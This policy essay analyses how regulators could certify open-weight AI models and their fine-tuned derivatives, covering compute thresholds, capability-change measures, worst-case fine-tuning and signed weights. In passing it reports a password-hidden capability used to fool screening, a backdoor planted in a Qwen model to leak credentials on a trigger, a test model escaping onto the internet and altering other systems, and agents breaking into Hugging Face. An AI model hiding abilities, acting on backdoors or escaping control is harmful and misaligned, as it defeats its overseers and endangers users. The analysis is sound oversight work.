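Distillation is harder to capture with a compute threshold, because someone other than the student model's developer uses most of the relevant compute. Epoch AI and the Google DeepMind writers say regulators could count three amounts of compute: training the student, training the teacher model, and running the teacher to produce the training material. They say current policies typically count only the student's training.

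The EU's rules go somewhat further for models with systemic risk and also count the compute used to generate private synthetic data. For Microsoft's phi-4, which relied unusually heavily on synthetic data, this came to about a quarter of the pretraining compute. But if someone else generated and published the data, a modifier doesn't have to count that compute.

The Commission excludes public synthetic data because a developer may be unable to distinguish it from other public text. Counting the teacher's own training would also be impractical. If OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, any small model fine-tuned on a few thousand of GPT-4's answers would exceed the systemic-risk threshold. Regulators would have to deal with thousands of weak models to catch a few strong ones.

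A rule could instead depend on whether the modifier used a teacher model more capable than the base model, without converting the teacher's contribution into FLOP. This would cover the case that compute thresholds handle worst, but a regulator would have to rely on modifiers to disclose where their data came from.

### The case for counting compute

The Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect measure of what a model can do. It uses compute because a single number reflects both the size of the model and the amount of training data, and developers can estimate it fairly easily. Before starting, a modifier can work out whether a planned run will exceed the threshold. With a rule based on capability, the modifier would have to finish the training and test the result before knowing which duties applied.

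Testing for dangerous capabilities is also expensive and requires expertise that few modifiers have. If everyone who published a fine-tuned model had to prove it was no more dangerous than its base, most of the cost would fall on people who had changed nothing important, and a compute rule spares them the testing.

Large training runs are also visible to other companies. SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to check whether customers using enough compute to train a covered model intended to do so. A similar check wouldn't work for the $42,000 run in the example, because the run would look like any of thousands of ordinary jobs.

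Epoch AI and the Google DeepMind writers accept several of these advantages. Developers allocate compute before training, auditors can check it afterwards, and regulators can compare it between organisations. The writers also expect the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing in the models with the most compute. They conclude that a threshold could still help regulators decide which models to examine, although it would not measure how capable each model is.

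That defence works better for new models than for derivatives. Regulators looking for the strongest models can reasonably start with the largest training runs. But a certifier needs to know whether a derivative has become more dangerous than its base, and the size of a training run is a poor guide to how much a modification changes the model.

### Why critics think compute is becoming a worse guide

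According to the Epoch AI and Google DeepMind writers, pretraining accounted for 90–99% of a model's training compute when EU legislators drafted the AI Act, so total training FLOP was a fair indication of capability. Reasoning training has weakened that link. The writers compare GPT-4o with o1-high, a reasoning model they assume OpenAI built from it. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond and 50% on the hardest problems in a mathematics test, while o1-high scored 77% and 95%. They estimate that the reasoning training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, and that the same amount of extra pretraining would hardly have changed the scores.

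Longer reasoning at run time accounts for part of that gain. But if the estimate is roughly right, a modifier could have made the same improvement while staying below a third of the EU's threshold.

The paper also reports that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pretraining. If modifiers' use of compute grows at a similar rate, more of them will cross the one-third threshold. The Commission also expects more modifiers to cross it, and says it designed the rule mainly for the future because few modifications are large enough yet. But better methods also reduce the compute needed for a given gain, so modifiers may become able to improve models more without crossing the threshold.

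Compute thresholds also miss improvements from tools and software that modifiers add after training. One example is Claude Code, which makes Anthropic's models much better at programming by connecting them to other software. SB 1047 at least required the original developer to consider such additions in its safety tests. The EU's one-third threshold doesn't cover them because they involve no training.

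These rules regulate Google DeepMind's parent company, so the DeepMind writers have an interest in the outcome. They and their co-writers at Epoch AI recommend better compute measures, more use of capability tests, and rules for organisations or for specific uses of AI. They doubt that periodically adjusting the thresholds would be enough, because nobody understands well how different kinds of training combine.

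### Measuring the change directly

The AI Act already uses a different test for high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use to choose job applicants. A change counts as a "substantial modification" if the provider didn't foresee it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance with the law, or if it alters the system's intended purpose. The test depends on what the change does, regardless of the resources used. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that it doesn't transfer easily to general-purpose models, because they have no single intended purpose.

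They propose comparing the original and modified models on tests. One option is to score both models on several broad abilities and add up the differences:

d = |C₁ − C₁′| + |C₂ − C₂′| + … + |Cₙ − Cₙ′|

C₁ is the original model's level on the first ability, and C₁′ is the modified model's level. If d exceeds a chosen limit, the derivative counts as a new model. Pacchiardi and colleagues chose a sum because it works well when several modifiers change a model in turn. If one modifier raises an ability by 3 points and the next raises it by another 4, the final model is 7 points from the original, which equals the total of the two steps.

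The other option is to compare the two models' answers question by question. Two good models will often agree simply because both are right, so the researchers recommend a measure of agreement that corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is what two unrelated models with the same accuracy would show. If the observed agreement is 0.9 and the expected agreement is 0.7, κ is about 0.67. A value of 1 means the models give the same answers with complete confidence, and a low value suggests the modification changed the model a lot.

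Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the broad comparison, because the Act defines general-purpose models by their range of abilities. They accept that this comparison wouldn't treat a derivative as new if the derivative had improved at only a few tasks. It is therefore poorly suited to safety certification, since a large gain in virology would barely affect the total. Comparing answers to questions about one hazard would be more sensitive, but κ shows only that the answers have changed, so it would also fall if the derivative had become worse at virology. The sum of differences has the same problem, because it counts a loss of ability the same way as a gain.

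The researchers leave the limits for both measures to policymakers. To avoid testing every derivative, they suggest experiments to measure how well compute, the amount of data and other features of a modification predict the change in the model. Those experiments could show whether a third is a sensible fraction, and whether regulators should set different fractions for continued pretraining, reinforcement learning and distillation.

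## How could a certificate allow for later training?

A certifier can train the base model as extensively as a later modifier might, then certify the result. A regulator can instead require a new certificate when someone changes the model substantially, or limit the certificate to one exact set of files and leave every derivative uncertified. Other proposals would make the model's release depend on an evaluation.

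### Certifying the worst derivative a budget can buy

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned a copy of it to be as dangerous as possible. A certificate based on this method would require a model to stay below a danger threshold after such training with a stated budget. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* calls this kind of worst-case testing a crucial step for open-weight releases. It also recommends full-access audits, in which outside testers can retrain the weights, because testers who can only question a model can't measure what someone could add by modifying it. The institute's researchers rate these audits and training-data filtering among the most important techniques, but describe their ratings as best guesses.

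Suppose a test of laboratory troubleshooting gives scores from 0 to 100, and experts set the danger threshold at 70. The certifier removes the refusals from the model, tests the model, and then fine-tunes copies of it with three different budgets.

| Spending on worst-case fine-tuning | Score |
|---|---|
| Almost nothing (refusals removed) | 50 |
| $10,000 | 52 |
| $100,000 | 56 |
| $1 million | 60 |

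The model passes when the modifier has $1 million to spend, scoring 10 points below the limit of 70. Across the three runs, the score rises 4 points with each tenfold increase in spending. Measuring this trend required the two smaller runs, which add only 11% to the cost of the largest. If the trend continued, reaching 70 would take another two and a half tenfold increases, to about $316 million.

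### Safety margins and expiry dates

The margin shrinks as training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed for a given result falls tenfold each year, next year's $1 million will buy what $10 million buys today. The worst-case score for a modifier with $1 million then rises from 60 to 64 after one year and 68 after two, and reaches the danger line after two and a half. In general,

years until the line = (L − S) / (g × log₁₀ r)

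where L is the danger line, S the worst-case score, g the gain in points from a tenfold increase in spending, and r the yearly fall in the compute needed.

The certifier should also allow for error, because the test is imprecise and some modifiers may be better at fine-tuning than the certifier's engineers. The last column of the table sets aside 4 of the 10 points for such error. The rates come from the range of published estimates.

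| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Years until the line | Years with 4 points set aside |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 5.2 | 3.1 |
| 10 times | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 16 times | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 60 times | 1.4 | 0.8 |

A one-year certificate would be cautious enough at every rate except the highest. A model that scored 68 after worst-case training would also pass today, but the allowance for error would use up its margin, so the certifier should refuse it.

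The calculation assumes steady progress, and a certifier can't test methods that nobody has invented. A new method that improves a model as much as ten times the compute would, which is roughly what Epoch AI estimated for reasoning training, would use up 4 points at once. A stronger teacher model could have a similar effect. The certifier can repeat the test when such a method appears instead of waiting for the expiry date. It should also list the methods it tried, so that others can see what it left out. OpenAI's omission of continued pretraining, for example, matters to anyone who relies on the gpt-oss finding.

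A more basic weakness of expiry is that existing copies of the model will still work, even if companies stop relying on the lapsed certificate. The UK AI Security Institute points out that developers can make a harmful model obsolete sooner by offering a safer replacement. But before release, the certifier has to decide whether it is acceptable for someone with $1 million to reach the danger line in two or three years. It might be, if defences will have improved by then. If not, a one-year certificate doesn't justify publishing weights that will be available permanently.

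Staged release can improve the estimate. Before publishing the model, the developer gives a few outsiders access and watches what they do with it. If they are allowed to fine-tune the model and their version exceeds the certifier's worst-case score, the developer can still cancel the release.

### When would a modifier need a new certificate?

*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) suggests the US Federal Aviation Administration's type certification as one model for licensing AI. Under that system, anyone who makes a major change to a certified aircraft design needs a supplemental certificate for the change.

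For AI models, the worst-case test can set the threshold for recertification. In the example, the certifier has measured what $1 million of fine-tuning can do, so the certificate covers derivatives that cost less than that to train, and anyone who spends more needs a new certificate. The limit should be stated in FLOP (about 7 × 10²³ at $2 per chip-hour) because chip prices change, and it should count the compute that earlier modifiers used. Unlike the EU's one-third rule, this limit would come from an experiment on the model being certified.

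A capability trigger could work alongside the compute limit. A derivative that scores above 60 has exceeded the certifier's worst case. If its modifier spent less than $1 million, the certifier's test was too weak, which casts doubt on the certificate for the base model and all its other derivatives. A regulator who waited for a derivative to reach 70 would miss that warning.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) objects that the most dangerous modifications, those that remove safety guardrails, take so little compute that no compute threshold for a significant change will catch them. This objection is decisive against compute triggers for safeguard certificates, but it matters much less for a worst-case certificate, because the certifier has already removed the model's refusals. A modification that adds capability but takes little compute is still a problem if the certifier didn't think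 of it, which is why a capability trigger is needed as well.

### Who would notice a large modification?

A trigger works only if somebody finds out that a modifier has passed it.

| Who would report | What they can see | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Modifiers | The compute, data and teacher models they used | Anything they conceal or don't measure |
| Cloud providers | Large training runs on rented chips | Small runs, privately owned chips and foreign data centres |
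| Hosting sites | Derivatives that people publish, which the site can test | Derivatives that people keep private or offer only as a service |

Whoever modifies a model knows best what changed, but has the least reason to report it, especially if a new certificate would delay their product. Cursor, for example, didn't name its base model when it launched Composer 2. Penalties would make honest companies more careful, and Gomes notes that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes those who deploy modified models liable for defects. But someone who wants a more dangerous model won't report it, whatever the penalty.

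Cloud providers would notice a $1 million run, which takes about 700 chips for a month. A $10,000 run takes only seven, so it would look like ordinary business. Even with the large run, the provider may see only that a customer is using many chips, not which model the customer is training. Gomes proposes that chips keep verifiable records of training runs, and that runs without such records face a limit on compute. Gomes accepts that older chips, the scale of the system and civil liberties would cause difficulties. Another option is to let weights run only on approved chips. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes such a system from the company OPAQUE, but the system's public demonstration used synthetic evidence rather than real chips. A model locked to approved chips would also no longer be open in the usual sense.

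Hosting sites are in the best position to test derivatives. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* reports that Alibaba's Qwen models alone have 151,448 derivatives on Hugging Face. If a screening test used $5 of computing time per model, testing them all would cost about $760,000. Worst-case fine-tuning at $1 million per model would cost about $151 billion. A site could therefore screen every derivative and fully examine only the few that beat the base model's worst-case score.

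Modifiers could defeat simple screening. A derivative that refuses the questions will score low unless the site reads its answer probabilities, and a modifier could hide an ability behind a password, as Greenblatt and colleagues did. Sites also need to know which base model a derivative came from. Researchers are developing ways to trace a model's ancestry from its weights and to mark weights so that copies are recognisable. The UK AI Security Institute compares these methods to fingerprinting because they are useful even though people can evade them with some effort. It thinks the main obstacle is getting distribution platforms to adopt them.

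Hugging Face may soon be a less independent monitor. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reports that NVIDIA is expected to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. NVIDIA sells the chips that people use for fine-tuning and publishes its own open models, so a regulator would have reason to check the site's screening.

### Tying the certificate to one set of files

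A certificate can avoid predictions about derivatives by applying only to the files that the certifier examined. Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend part of what this requires in a white paper for companies that run open-weight models themselves, announced in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026). Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* quotes the white paper's advice to "establish provenance before behavior". A company should confirm that it has the files the developer published before testing how the model behaves. If the files have no signature, the company should record their integrity as an open risk.

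NVIDIA describes how signing works for the models it distributes:

1. Software computes a hash for every file, including the weights and settings. A hash is a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters even one weight.
2. The software puts all the hashes in a list, which can also include details such as the model's version and training settings.
3. The publisher signs the whole list with a private key.
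4. The user recomputes the hashes and checks the signature with the matching public key.

The Coalition for Secure AI (2025), an industry group, sees signing as a way to build trust between model developers and users. A certifier could sign the same list of hashes to show which model it had tested. Any derivative would have different hashes and so would start without a certificate.

This rule is strict enough that even harmless changes break the match. Many people compress a model to run it on a laptop, and the compressed copy would need its own certificate. This is partly justified, because according to the white paper, compressing a model or merging it with another can weaken its protections without affecting how well it does its tasks. A certifier could reduce the burden by publishing signed compressed versions along with the original.

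A signature also shows only who signed the files and that nobody has changed them since. The security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented chip to hide a backdoor in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, making it leak a project's passwords and keys in response to a certain trigger. ProjectDiscovery could have given that model a valid signature, so users would still have needed to decide whether to trust the signer.

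File-specific certificates help a hospital or bank check whether its copy still has the safeguards that were tested. They don't stop someone who wants to remove those safeguards and doesn't care about certification. A safeguard certificate should therefore apply only to signed files, while an inability certificate should use the signature to identify the base model and then state which derivatives it covers.

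Testing tools may make it cheaper to certify derivatives separately. On 1 December, NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, a free suite developed with Microsoft and others. It combines risk definitions, tests, and training to correct the weaknesses they find. The risk definitions are also used in a public index that compares how models handle harmful and legitimate requests. That index measures behaviour, so a good score wouldn't show that a model lacks dangerous abilities.

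### Making release depend on an evaluation

None of these designs specifies what should happen to a model that fails. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, recommended criteria for deciding which models need testing before anyone releases their weights. Its report also listed possible restrictions, from staged release to licences and export controls. Özcan and colleagues likewise want how open a model is to depend on a risk assessment and demonstrated safety.

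In October 2026, the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposed giving American AI companies the antitrust exemption they want so that they can cooperate against security threats and the copying of their models. In return, the companies would have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model passes an independent risk evaluation. The institute hopes to win back developers from Chinese models, which had 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American ones.

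The schedule is the weak point for safety. Failing a model would disrupt a timetable that other companies had planned around, and the developer would risk losing its exemption. The institute admits that the models must be strong enough to beat Chinese ones yet safe enough to publish, and that few models would be both. The UK AI Security Institute has found that the best open models are only four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, so a competitive release may be nearly as dangerous as the most dangerous models in existence. The bargain could still work if a company whose model failed an evaluation could release a weaker one instead, and if the evaluators fine-tuned each model before passing it.

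*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) proposes paying developers rather than restricting them. The US government would commit a fixed sum, tens of billions of dollars in all, and pay American companies only once their open models met set criteria for performance and safety. A derivative might become dangerously capable a year after the payment, so the government would do better to hold back part of the money until the first certificate expired.

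Licensing would be more forceful, but in the United States it raises the question of whether weights are speech. In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, Rozenshtein (2024) argues that weights mainly serve as instructions for machines, unlike source code, which people use to express ideas to each other. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* also concludes that the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers the question unsettled but still recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system.

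When the government licenses speech, American courts generally expect clear standards, quick decisions and access to a judge. A maximum score after worst-case fine-tuning is a fairly clear standard, but quick decisions are harder to promise. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a plan that would require the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to test models, and would let a developer release its model if the centre missed a deadline. The institute observes that the strength of such a requirement depends on the centre's capacity to finish the tests. Worst-case fine-tuning takes longer than ordinary testing, so the centre would need more staff and chips to meet the same deadline.

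Export controls can stop a company from giving foreigners access to a model. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, reports that in June the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could use Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide. Nobody could switch off a model whose weights had been published. Khawam concludes that export controls on open models can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

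An article in Just Security objects that such controls would do little about misuse within the country and would force developers to check users' identities, which would defeat the purpose of open release. Another warns that closing American open models would push users around the world toward Chinese ones. Both objections are strong against a general ban but weaker against withholding only the few models that fail a worst-case test, although a foreign developer might still release something similar.

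### The case for including open models in government reviews

The Trump administration's voluntary reviews reportedly leave out open-weight models. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) argues that the reasons for reviewing closed models also apply to open ones. During security testing, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet because of a testing company's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy thinks it makes no sense to test that version less thoroughly just because more people will be able to run it.

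Critics reply that testing an open model's guardrails is pointless when anyone can remove them. MacCarthy answers that fine-tuning can remove a closed model's guardrails too, and that this is no reason to leave them out. But a company that hosts its own model can monitor customers' fine-tuning and cut them off. Reviewers could answer the critics better by removing the guardrails before testing the model.

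MacCarthy would also ban models that fail. Opponents say that weights spread around the world within minutes, so a ban would stop only the law-abiding, which he compares to the argument that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. He thinks bad actors might not find a banned model easy to get, because they would have to download it from a site such as Hugging Face or run it on a cloud service from a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and a US ban can reach those services. He also thinks a ban would make a dangerous model inconvenient and unattractive for ordinary users.

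The comparison with guns is limited because someone has to manufacture each gun, while one surviving copy of the weights can supply everybody. A ban after publication would so do little against a skilled attacker. A review before publication is much more promising because it applies to the developer, usually a known company with a lot to lose. It can't stop a developer in another country, so MacCarthy proposes cooperating with China, using access to the American market as leverage.

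Gomes expects restrictions to push people toward informal channels and foreign providers that nobody can audit. He cites a case in which American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. In a survey, 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. These examples show that people evade controls on chips and software, but not how many would bother to find a banned model when legal ones are almost as good.

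### Burden and false assurance

Reviews could also burden people who do no harm. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* argues that mandatory testing would favour large companies that can afford months of legal and compliance costs. In the worked example, the fine-tuning alone costs $1.11 million, which a small developer may not have. The certifier could spare most small developers this expense by first running a cheap test without refusals. A model that scored 25 would be 45 points below the danger line, and would not need the expensive runs unless a $10,000 run produced a surprisingly large gain.

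When regulators withhold a model, defenders lose access to it too. In a letter opposing a ban on open weights, Microsoft (2026) accepts that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but says defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, for example, safeguards on leading closed models blocked the staff's requests for help analysing the attack, so they ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own servers. A danger line for hacking would have to take such uses into account. A strict line is easier to justify in biology, because few people outside specialist laboratories need help with dangerous pathogens.

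The Washington Examiner piece also predicts that a federal test of the original release could be obsolete within days, while giving users "a misleading government-approved glow". That is a fair description of a test of refusals. A worst-case certificate should last longer because the certifier has already tried what modifiers are likely to do in those first days. It could still mislead people who read "certified" as "safe", so it should state only what the evidence supports. For the model in the example, an accurate certificate would read: "In October 2026, no version that we trained for up to $1 million scored above 60 on this test, where 70 is the danger line. We did not test larger budgets, and this finding expires in October 2027."
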